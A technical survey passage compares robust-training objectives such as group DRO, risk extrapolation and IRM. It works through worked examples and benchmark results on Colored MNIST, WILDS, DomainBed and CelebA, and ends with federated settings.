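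The result is different when the gap comes from an unreliable feature. Suppose that $X_1$ has variance 1, that $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 2, and that $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance $v$, where $v$ is 1 in one training environment and 4 in the other. Eastwood and colleagues use this setup with randomly drawn values of $v$. The rule $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

$$R_v(a,b)=(1-a-b)^2+2(1-b)^2+vb^2$$

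The two risks are equal only if $b=0$, and the best such rule is $X_1$ alone.

| Rule | $b$ | $v=1$ | $v=4$ | $v=10$ | $v=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 12.00 |
| MM-REx, $q_{\min}=-2$ | 0.17 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 4.17 |
| Equal risks | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Equalising the training risks again raises both of them, but here it also protects against a noisier $X_2$. It performs better than group DRO if $v$ rises above 10 and worse if $v$ stays below 10. It is impossible to tell from the training data whether $v$ will exceed 10.

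Levelling down can also help when there is no spurious feature, if the model is too limited to handle every input. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, a mistake incurs a loss of 4 on rare inputs and 1 on common ones. The model fails on a share $p$ of the rare inputs and $1-p$ of the common ones. If 5% of inputs are rare in one training environment and 10% in the other, group DRO sets $p=1$, for risks of 0.2 and 0.4. Equalising the risks requires $p=0.2$, which gives a risk of 0.8 in every environment. In a new environment where 60% of inputs are rare, the group DRO model's risk is 2.4 and the equal-risk model's is still 0.8.

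### Negative weights and real environments

In the table of rules above, MM-REx with $q_{\min}=-2$ gives the training environments weights of −2 and 3. The resulting mixture's density is negative where $X_2$ is close to $Y$. But with squared loss, the risk of a linear rule depends only on averages of squares and products, and the mixture has the same averages as a real environment with $v=3\times4-2\times1=10$.

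Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, turn this into a general method, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). If $R_0$ is the lowest of the environment risks and the shares $\omega_e$ sum to one, DRIG minimises

$$R_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(R_e-R_0)$$

With $\gamma=1$, this objective is the pooled risk, and a large enough $\gamma$ gives the lowest-risk environment a negative weight. With equal shares and $\gamma=6$, the objective selects the same rule as MM-REx with $q_{\min}=-2$. They prove that, for linear causal models with one environment where the noise is weakest in every direction, the objective equals the largest risk over a set of real interventions. The training environments determine the directions of these interventions, and $\gamma$ sets their strength. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic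 Environments*, note that DRIG can also train non-linear models, but the proof does not automatically extend to them.

### From equal risks to causes

Equal risks can also identify the causes of the label. Krueger and colleagues prove this under three conditions: the inputs include all of the label's direct causes, the environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the label is equally noisy at every input.

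Their theorem for linear models and squared loss requires three different interventions on each input, where an intervention fixes the input at a chosen value whatever its usual causes. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a model has equal risks but some wrong coefficients. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, choose one, $X_j$, that does not affect any of the others.
2. Fix $X_j$ at the value $x$. The model's error is now $\delta x+U$, where $\delta$ is the mistake in the coefficient and $U$ does not depend on $x$.
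3. The risk is therefore $\delta^2x^2+2\delta x\,\mathbb E[U]+\mathbb E[U^2]$, a quadratic in $x$.
4. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so three different values of $x$ cannot all give the same risk unless $\delta=0$.

Two interventions on an input may not be enough to show that a rule's risk depends on it. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, a rule that uses $X_2$ has the same risk when an experimenter fixes $X_2$ at 1 as at −1, and the risk differs only at a third value, such as 2. With 20 inputs, the theorem requires 60 interventions.

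A second theorem covers models of any form, with a loss such as cross-entropy that is lowest only when the predicted probabilities are correct. Among models whose risks are equal under every possible intervention on the inputs, the one with the lowest risk predicts the true distribution of the label given its causes. The theorem requires infinitely many environments, and Krueger and colleagues offer it only as insight.

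Eastwood and colleagues replace the interventions with a more general condition. Let $u$ be the causal coefficients minus the model's, $C_e$ the covariance matrix of the inputs, and $k_e$ their covariance with the noise in $Y$. In environment $e$, the model's risk exceeds the causal model's by

$$u^\top C_eu+2u^\top k_e$$

If $u=0$ is the only choice that makes this difference the same in every environment and no greater than zero, the causal model has the lowest risk of all linear models whose risk is equal across environments. The two environments with $v=1$ and $v=4$ meet this condition, so six interventions are not needed in this case. However, a method based on equal risks can find the causal model only if that model has the same risk in every environment.

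### Noise that differs between environments

The three-variable example in the section on IRM violates that requirement, because the variance $s$ of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The risk, $s[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2]+b^2$, is the same in both only if the bracket is zero, so $a=0$ and $b=1$. V-REx with a very large $\beta$ therefore selects $X_2$ alone, which has a risk of 1 in both environments but is the shortcut that IRM rejects. IRM requires only that the average of $Y$ given $X_1$ stays the same, so the change in noise does not violate its condition.

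Krueger and colleagues report this failure themselves. In one simulation with changing label noise, the average squared error in the coefficients of the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for REx and 0.1 for IRM. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), equal risks in this kind of model select the causal rule if only the noise in $X_2$ changes, and the anti-causal rule if only the noise in $Y$ changes. If both vary freely, no rule has equal risks, because equality would require $b$ to be both 0 and 1.

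Krueger and colleagues found that subtracting the variance of the labels from each risk as a baseline did not fix the problem. The example suggests why. The variance of $Y$ is $2s$, half of which comes from $X_1$ and is predictable. After the subtraction, the best rules with equal scores across environments predict either zero for every input or $2X_1$. Subtracting $s$ would give the right answer, but $s$ is the error that remains once the causes are known. The lowest achievable risk in each environment, which is the baseline for excess risk, cannot replace $s$ because the models that achieve it rely on $X_2$.

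### Noise that differs between inputs

Equalising risks can also mislead when the label's relation to its causes is fixed but some inputs are harder than others. Suppose an invariant rule is wrong on 10% of easy inputs and 40% of hard ones. If 80% of inputs are easy in one environment and 20% are easy in another, the rule's error is 16% in the first and 34% in the second. V-REx penalises this gap even though the rule uses no spurious feature.

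*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) removes the gap by reweighting. Before comparing the risks of two environments, it multiplies each example's loss by the density of that example's invariant features in the other environment. In the first environment, easy inputs then count for 0.8 × 0.2 and hard ones for 0.2 × 0.8. The products are the same in the second environment, so the weighted error is 0.08 in both. The training objective is the total ordinary risk plus a penalty on the squared differences between the weighted risks.

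For linear regression, Wong and colleagues prove that equalising the weighted risks across environments rules out spurious features if there are more environments than spurious features and the reweighted environments are not degenerate. They show that degeneracy has probability zero when the weights are ratios of densities, but only conjecture this for the products of densities they use in practice. The weights also depend on the invariant features, which the method is meant to find. Their algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the densities and training the model, and is not guaranteed to converge.

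Wong and colleagues tested the penalties on a version of Colored MNIST in which the chance of a wrong label depends on the digit. With the same mix of digits in each environment, the V-REx penalty was zero for a rule based on the digit and 0.0054 for one based on colour. With different mixes, it was 0.0011 for the digit rule and lower, at 0.0004, for the colour rule, which is the wrong one. The weighted penalty was zero for the digit rule and 0.0008 for the colour rule. Networks trained with the weighted penalty also reached 74.7% accuracy on the version with different mixes, against 58.2% for V-REx, although Wong and colleagues chose among models using validation data from the test environment. Their method assumes that the label has the same distribution given the invariant features in every environment, so it does not solve the earlier problem of $s=10$ and $s=20$.

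Sometimes the form of the label determines how the noise varies. For a yes-or-no label that is yes with probability $p$, the expected squared error of predicting $p$ is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and 0.24 at $p=0.6$. Dividing each squared error by $p(1-p)$ makes the expected value 1 at every input. Polinelli, Vinciotti and Wit (2024), in *Causal generalized linear models via Pearson risk invariance*, use this scaled error, called the Pearson risk, to search for causes in models such as logistic and Poisson regression. They require this risk to be invariant and the causal parameters to maximise the expected likelihood given the causes. For these two kinds of regression, the scale of the noise is known in advance, and they show that a single environment can be enough to identify the causal model.

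## The objectives tested on the same data

Minimax training and invariance penalties can select different models from the same training data, though how that data is divided into groups often matters more than the objective. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule misclassifies 10% of the images in one training environment and 20% in the other, while the shape rule misclassifies 25% in both. Group DRO therefore selects colour, and an objective that requires equal risks selects shape. A model that follows colour on a random share $t$ of the images and shape on the rest has error rates of $0.25-0.15t$ and $0.25-0.05t$ in the two environments, which are equal only at $t=0$.

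If the same images are split into four groups, one for each combination of label and colour, the colour rule is always right on two groups and always wrong on the other two. The minimax objective, too, then selects shape.

| Division of the training images | Colour rule's errors | Shape rule's errors | Lower largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two environments | 10%, 20% | 25%, 25% | Colour |
| Two labels, or two colours | 15%, 15% | 25%, 25% | Colour |
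| Four combinations of label and colour | 0%, 0%, 100%, 100% | 25% in each | Shape |

With the four groups, even equal weighting favours the shape rule, because its average error is 25% and the colour rule's is 50%. The test environment, where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, is a mixture of these groups but lies far outside the mixtures of the two training environments. The reversal of the colours is therefore a subpopulation shift if the colours were recorded and a new environment otherwise.

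The four groups do not suit IRM. Each contains a single label, so the exact IRM condition holds only for features that separate the labels perfectly, and the flipped labels make that impossible. V-REx does not have this problem, because the shape rule has the same risk in all four groups.

Krueger and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, trained networks on the two environments. The table gives accuracy in percent.

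| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

These results fit the arithmetic. Group DRO and ERM learned mostly colour, and the other three methods learned mostly shape. But Krueger and colleagues took their settings from Arjovsky and colleagues and note that some of the figures came from tuning on the test set.

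Good settings can also be rare. Krueger and colleagues added covariate shift in three variants of the dataset by changing the mix of classes, digits or shades between the training environments, then tried 340 random settings per method. At strong levels of shift, V-REx did better than guessing with 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings in the three variants, while IRM did so with none. Both methods are therefore of little use to someone who can't identify the few good settings.

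### Choosing a model without the test data

DomainBed, a suite of tests by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, lets researchers choose settings by accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. Krueger and colleagues report that, with this rule, ERM scored 52.0% on Colored MNIST, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%.

These scores are not directly comparable with the 68.7% above, because DomainBed holds out each of the three environments in turn and averages the results. When the environment with reversed colours is in the training data, colour is a poor guide overall, and a shape rule can reach 75% on the held-out environment. When the reversed environment is held out, the colour rule gets 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53%, which is close to all three scores. Every method therefore probably learned colour when the reversed environment was held out, the one case where an invariance penalty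 should have helped.

The validation rule is enough to cause this. In that case the colour rule scores 85% on the validation data and the shape rule 75%. A penalty strong enough to stop the classifier from using colour therefore lowers validation accuracy by ten points, and the search rejects it. Selecting by accuracy on the worse of the two environments doesn't help, since colour still leads by 80% to 75%. Selecting for the smallest gap between environments would favour shape, but it would also favour a classifier that guesses at random. Selecting by accuracy on the worst combination of label and colour favours the shape rule, by 75% to 0%. But this requires colour labels, and if the training images had them, balanced sampling would be enough.

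Tuning on the test environment reveals too much, because anyone with labelled test images could see that the link between colour and label had reversed, predict the opposite of what colour suggested in training, and be right 90% of the time. Krueger and colleagues themselves call access to the test environment inappropriate in domain generalization.

A compromise is to validate on a different distribution shift from the one used for testing. Experiments with simulated robots did this by adding spurious features to the observations, tuning on one task and testing on two others. V-REx did better than IRM and ERM on both test tasks, over ten runs. This result is more convincing than the one on Colored MNIST, although the comparison does not include group DRO.

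When group labels are missing, worst-class accuracy can sometimes replace worst-group accuracy for deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules on six datasets with the best stopping point in hindsight. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points of worst-group accuracy on average, while choosing by overall accuracy lost 15.0. Worst-class accuracy works well when the neglected group belongs to a rare class, like the blond men in CelebA. It would fail on Colored MNIST, where a model that predicts from colour is 85% accurate on both classes.

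### Shifts from real applications

Koh and colleagues ran ERM, IRM and group DRO on the WILDS datasets, and each figure comes from at least three runs. They tuned on a separate validation set with its own distribution shift, such as photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. Higher is better throughout the table, and all figures except the correlation are percentages.

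| Data | Measure | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | F1 averaged over species | 31.0 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour tissue | Average accuracy | 70.3 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | Average accuracy | 29.9 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | Average precision | 27.2 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat fields | Accuracy averaged over domains | 51.2 | – | 47.9 |
| Online comments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
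| Satellite images, land use | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Satellite images, wealth | Worst urban or rural correlation | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of users | 53.8 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Computer code | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

The two methods beat ERM only on the comments, the one dataset with pure subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues attribute IRM's gain there to their implementation, which samples the rare groups more often, rather than to the penalty. They give the same explanation for the gain from CORAL, which penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of the features. CORAL was also slightly ahead of ERM on the wildlife photographs (32.8 against 31.0) but behind it on the other datasets where they tried it.

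The first five datasets test only domain generalization, where group DRO has no guarantee, so its poor results there are unsurprising. IRM is meant to help with new domains, yet it did worse than group DRO on eight of the nine datasets where both ran, though several of these gaps are within the variation between runs. IRM's largest drops relative to ERM are probably partly due to tuning. Without its penalty, IRM is ERM with equally weighted domains, so a fall from 29.9% to 8.2% on the cell images suggests either that the search included no penalty weak enough or that equal weighting was harmful.

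When Koh and colleagues added examples from the test distribution to the training data, ERM's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6% on land use and from 29.9% to 39.8% on the cell images. One model can do well on both old and new domains, so neither impossibly hard test domains nor an unavoidable trade-off explains the poor results.

Results are similar on DomainBed's images of everyday objects, where the domains are separate photo collections or styles such as photographs and sketches. Krueger and colleagues ran V-REx on three of these datasets and took the other figures from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The table gives accuracy in percent.

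| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.9 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 66.6 | 66.7 |

No method differs from ERM by more than 1.3 points. The validation data here comes from the training domains, so the search may have selected weak penalties, as on Colored MNIST. WILDS does not have this problem, so its results are stronger evidence against the penalties in their current form.

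### Four groups or thousands

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) compared seven methods with standard training. For each dataset, it used the same network and search procedure for every method, and tuned on validation accuracy averaged equally over the groups. The table gives test accuracy on CelebA in percent.

| Training | Dark-haired men | Blond men | Dark-haired women | Blond women |
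|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3 | 42.8 | 95.9 | 83.3 |
| Upweighting | 89.3 | 77.8 | 87.4 | 95.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.2 | 80.0 | 90.9 | 92.1 |
| IRMv1 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 95.9 | 83.6 |

Group DRO nearly doubled accuracy on blond men and lowered it on both dark-haired groups. IRMv1 had almost no effect. Each figure comes from one run, and the test set has only 180 blond men, so the accuracy gap between IRMv1 and standard training amounts to four men. The gap between IRMv1 and group DRO is far too large to be due to chance.

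But the comparison puts IRMv1 at a disadvantage, because Shrestha and colleagues used the four groups as its environments and each group contains only one hair colour. Their search selected the weakest penalty they tried, $\lambda=1$, which suggests that stronger penalties made the results worse. They also used a weight decay (a form of L2 penalty) of 0.1 for group DRO and none for IRMv1. IRMv1's 40.6% is close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from group DRO without strong regularization, so the difference in regularization may explain part of the gap.

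Group DRO and IRMv1 both did worse than standard training when the data contained many shortcuts at once. Shrestha and colleagues tested this with Biased MNIST, in which seven features of an image, such as background colour, texture and the shapes around the digit, each match the digit in 70% of training images and 10% of test images. Standard training reached 42.0% accuracy on the test data. When only the shapes around the digit were labelled, group DRO reached 25.2% and IRMv1 38.3%. When all seven features were labelled, they reached 16.6% and 21.8%.

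More labels made both methods worse because each extra feature multiplies the number of possible groups by ten. Seven features give at least ten million combinations, so nearly every group is empty or holds a single image, and the worst group is just the image with the highest loss. Upweighting improved, from 21.5% to 44.0%. When every group has one member, upweighting gives all images the same weight, which is equivalent to standard training.

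A test on questions about photographs varied the number of groups more directly. Standard training averaged 44.8% across questions with common and rare answers.

| Groups defined by | Number of groups | Group DRO | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common or rare answer | 2 | 46.9 | 47.2 |
| Type of answer | 115 | 10.8 | 40.4 |
| Answer | 1,833 | 28.6 | 35.8 |
| Type of answer and main concept | 133,328 | 19.4 | 33.8 |

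Both methods gained slightly with two groups but lost with more groups, and group DRO's losses were much larger. These are also single runs, and Shrestha and colleagues tuned on a tenth of the data, but losses of up to 34 points are too large to be due to chance. The losses fit the theory for agnostic federated learning, where many small clients weaken the guarantee.

Shrestha and colleagues also varied the weights of the groups in the validation score, from favouring rare groups to favouring common ones. On CelebA, group DRO's accuracy on blond men changed greatly with these weights. IRMv1's accuracy was stable, but no better than that of standard training.

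Yang and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 20 algorithms, including group DRO and IRM, on 12 datasets. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm and reran the best setting three times. In their hardest condition, no group labels are available, so group DRO can only treat the classes as groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 64.5%, against 59.9% for ERM. CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, accounts for 60% of that gain, with a rise from 41.7% to 74.7%. Group DRO scored below ERM on five of the 12 datasets. Sampling the classes equally averaged 64.3%, so the minimax objective added almost nothing beyond what balancing the classes achieved.

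They also sorted the datasets by type of shift and rebalanced either the last layer or the rest of the network. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points.

| Type of shift | Rebalancing the earlier layers | Rebalancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attribute absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

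Reweighting helps when the network has already learned useful features but combines them badly, as Izmailov and colleagues found for spurious correlations. It does not help with attributes that never occur in training. An invariance penalty could in principle do better on those attributes, but Yang and colleagues found that existing algorithms made no progress on them.

### Groups inferred from a biased model

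Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic generalisation with group invariant predictions*, compared the two families when nobody supplies the groups. They trained a network by ERM for one epoch and used environment inference to split the images into a majority that fits the shortcut and a minority that does not. They then used each method to train on these two groups.

The paper's own method, predictive group invariance (PGI), compares predictions instead of risks. For each class, it averages the predicted probabilities over the majority examples and over the minority examples, then penalises the KL divergence between the two averages. If the network is 99% sure that red chairs are chairs but only 60% sure about other chairs, the penalty pushes the two figures closer together. This is stricter than comparing average losses, as V-REx does, because two groups can have the same loss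 while the network confuses them with different classes.

The datasets contain coloured digits, and cut-out objects placed on plain colours or on photographs of places. In the shifted test sets, each object appears with the colour or background that belonged to another class in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Digits, shifted | Objects on colours, shifted | Objects on colours, unshifted | Objects on places, shifted |
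|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 38.7 | 1.1 | 90.6 | 29.2 |
| IRMv1 | 55.2 | 2.1 | 91.6 | 28.8 |
| REx | 71.2 | 2.7 | 91.7 | 29.6 |
| Group DRO | 79.2 | 43.2 | 43.1 | 31.8 |
| Downweighted majority | 84.9 | 49.1 | 42.4 | 30.4 |
| PGI | 98.5 | 51.6 | 78.2 | 36.3 |

Group DRO beat IRMv1 and REx on all three shifted sets, and giving the majority a fixed lower weight beat group DRO on two of them. On plain colours, both weighting methods halved accuracy on ordinary data. PGI had the best accuracy on every shifted set and lost less accuracy on ordinary data. These results are evidence against comparing only risks or scaling gradients, but not against invariance in general. However, the tests are synthetic, and PGI's inventors ran them.

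On the places dataset, the inferred split was only about 80% accurate. Using the true split raised PGI's score from 36.3% to 42.7%, so errors in the inferred groups lowered the score by about as much as the choice of method raised it.

Ahmed and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on which rare examples the data contains. In their dataset, the minority digits have colours that no majority digit has. When they instead gave minority digits the majority colours of other digits, the training data contained direct evidence against the colour shortcut, and ERM alone reached 97.6% on the shifted test.

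The main results rely on a validation set that includes some of the same kind of shift. The validation shift need not match the test shift, since PGI still scored 97.5% on the shifted digits when the validation colours were new but not swapped between digits. With ordinary, unshifted validation data, its score fell to 58.2%, well above ERM's 38.7%.

### Label noise as an explanation

Ahmed and colleagues criticise the original Colored MNIST because it needs flipped labels to make ERM fail. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) develops that observation into a theory of when the other methods should outperform ERM.

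Suppose that a shortcut matches the true label on a share $\gamma$ of $n$ training examples, and that noise then flips a share $\eta$ of the labels. A large network can fit everything by memorising whatever its rule gets wrong. With the invariant features it has to memorise the $\eta n$ flipped examples. With the shortcut it has to memorise $[\gamma\eta+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)]n$. The difference is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

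For $n=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shortcut costs ten extra memorised examples without noise and only five when $\eta=0.25$. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest parameters, and each memorised example makes the parameters larger. In a linear model, Qiao and Low prove that the shortcut solution is smaller, with high probability, if

$$\lVert w_{\text{inv}}\rVert^2-\lVert w_{\text{spu}}\rVert^2\ \ge\ n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C$$

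where the left side measures how much simpler the shortcut is, and $C$ is the average cost of memorising one example. Noise and a stronger shortcut both lower the right side, and more data raises it. In simulations with the values above, ERM classified the rare group almost perfectly without noise and got steadily worse as noise increased.

Invariance penalties may resist this because they discourage memorising. For an example with label 1 and output $\phi$, where $\sigma(\phi)$ is the predicted probability of label 1, IRMv1 multiplies the ordinary gradient by

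$$1+2\lambda\phi\,[\sigma(\phi)+\phi\,\sigma(\phi)(1-\sigma(\phi))-1]$$

When $\phi=0.5$ (a predicted probability of 62%) and $\lambda=100$, this factor is −25, so the update pushes the prediction back towards 50% instead of making the network more confident in the label. The real effect is weaker because the formula treats each example as having its own penalty, while IRMv1 squares an average over the whole environment, where the terms for different examples can cancel.

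On a noisy version of Colored MNIST, IRM and V-REx stayed more accurate than ERM as noise increased, and group DRO was only slightly behind them. This looks inconsistent with group DRO's 22.3% in the earlier experiment, but the difference may come from when the labels are flipped. In the original dataset, the labels are flipped before the colours are assigned, so colour predicts the flipped labels better than shape does. In Qiao and Low's theory, the labels are flipped afterwards. If Qiao and Low's images follow the theory, then at 25% noise the colour rule misclassifies 30% of one environment and 35% of the other, while the shape rule misclassifies 25% of each, so the minimax objective also selects shape. After four times as many training steps, group DRO memorised the noisy labels just as ERM did, while IRM and V-REx largely did not.

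The advantage disappeared on real photographs. Qiao and Low started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and divided Waterbirds and CelebA either into the usual four groups or into two environments. The second environment has twice as many of the rare examples as the first. ERM also weights the parts equally here, so with four groups it amounts to balanced training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, without added noise.

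| Dataset | Division | ERM | Group DRO | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Two environments | 81.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| | Four groups | 86.7 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 87.4 |
| CelebA | Two environments | 71.7 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 73.9 |
| | Four groups | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 89.3 |

On CelebA, the choice of objective hardly matters once the groups are right. Going from two environments to four groups added 13 to 16 points for every method, while methods using the same grouping differ by less than four points.

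IRM's 88.0% on CelebA is more than twice the 40.6% that Shrestha and colleagues measured with the same four groups. The studies used different networks, training lengths and hyperparameter searches, and these choices evidently affected the result far more than the penalty did. Qiao and Low tried only 20 settings per method and admit that their group DRO results are well below those of Sagawa and colleagues.

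Flipping 10% of the labels lowered nearly every score sharply but did not favour one family. On CelebA, V-REx beat ERM by 69.9% to 65.4% with two environments, but lost to it by 60.2% to 63.1% with four groups. On four DomainBed datasets with 10% or 25% noise, group DRO beat both IRM and V-REx in seven of eight comparisons, sometimes by only a tenth of a point. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, did best overall, with ERM close behind.

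Qiao and Low suggest that pretraining shortens training, which leaves the model less time to memorise examples, and that the environments may be too similar for a penalty to work. Based on the Waterbirds counts, the background matches the bird in about 97% of images in one of their environments and 93% in the other. In Colored MNIST, the colour matches the label in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other.

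In their 2026 work on environment diversity, Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring such differences before blaming the algorithm. Their diagnostic computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, takes the range across environments, and reports the median over all features. On Colored MNIST the range is 0.2 for colour and zero for shape. In a large network, the median can miss the problem because it stays near zero if only a few of several hundred features encode a shortcut that changes across environments, so the largest ranges would be worth reporting too.

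A modest gain is possible when the noise in the labels is natural. In *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, Adragna, Creager and colleagues adapted Colored MNIST to the task of recognising toxic comments. A mention of a particular identity took the place of colour and agreed with the label at the same rates. They added no noise, since people already disagree about what is toxic, and trained only a linear classifier on the output of a pretrained language model.

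| Identity | ERM, test accuracy | IRM, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Muslim | 48.6 | 57.0 |
| LGBTQ | 55.7 | 60.5 |
| Neurodiverse | 63.0 | 62.5 |

IRM gained five to ten points on three identities and nothing on the fourth. Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier free of the shortcut could reach 80%, so IRM achieved less than half of the possible gain. They also found that IRM relied on comment length, which predicted toxicity equally well in both training environments but hardly causes it. The training data contain all four combinations of identity and label, so balanced sampling was possible, but the study did not test it.

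### Invariance penalties for clients

Clients in a federated network can serve as environments, and each objective then requires different work from the server and the clients. IRMv1 is easy to distribute because its penalty is a sum with one term per client. Each client can add its term to its local loss, and the server can average the updates as usual. But a client with 100 examples has to split them into two batches of 50 to estimate the penalty without bias. A client that holds only one class also has the same problem as the single-label groups in CelebA.

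V-REx requires comparing losses across clients, so the server would collect them and return a weight to each client, much as in agnostic federated learning. Unlike in agnostic federated learning, these weights can be negative, and a client with a negative weight would train to increase its own loss. One small step in that direction is harmless, but over many local steps a cross-entropy loss can rise without limit before the server can correct the weight. V-REx therefore probably needs either frequent communication or a floor on the weights.

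The choice of test clients could decide a comparison of these objectives in advance. Agnostic federated learning optimises accuracy on the worst existing client, and an invariant model may lose some of that accuracy by design. The invariance penalties are meant to improve accuracy on clients that join after training, but they can show an advantage there only if the existing clients already differ in how much they rely on the shortcut.
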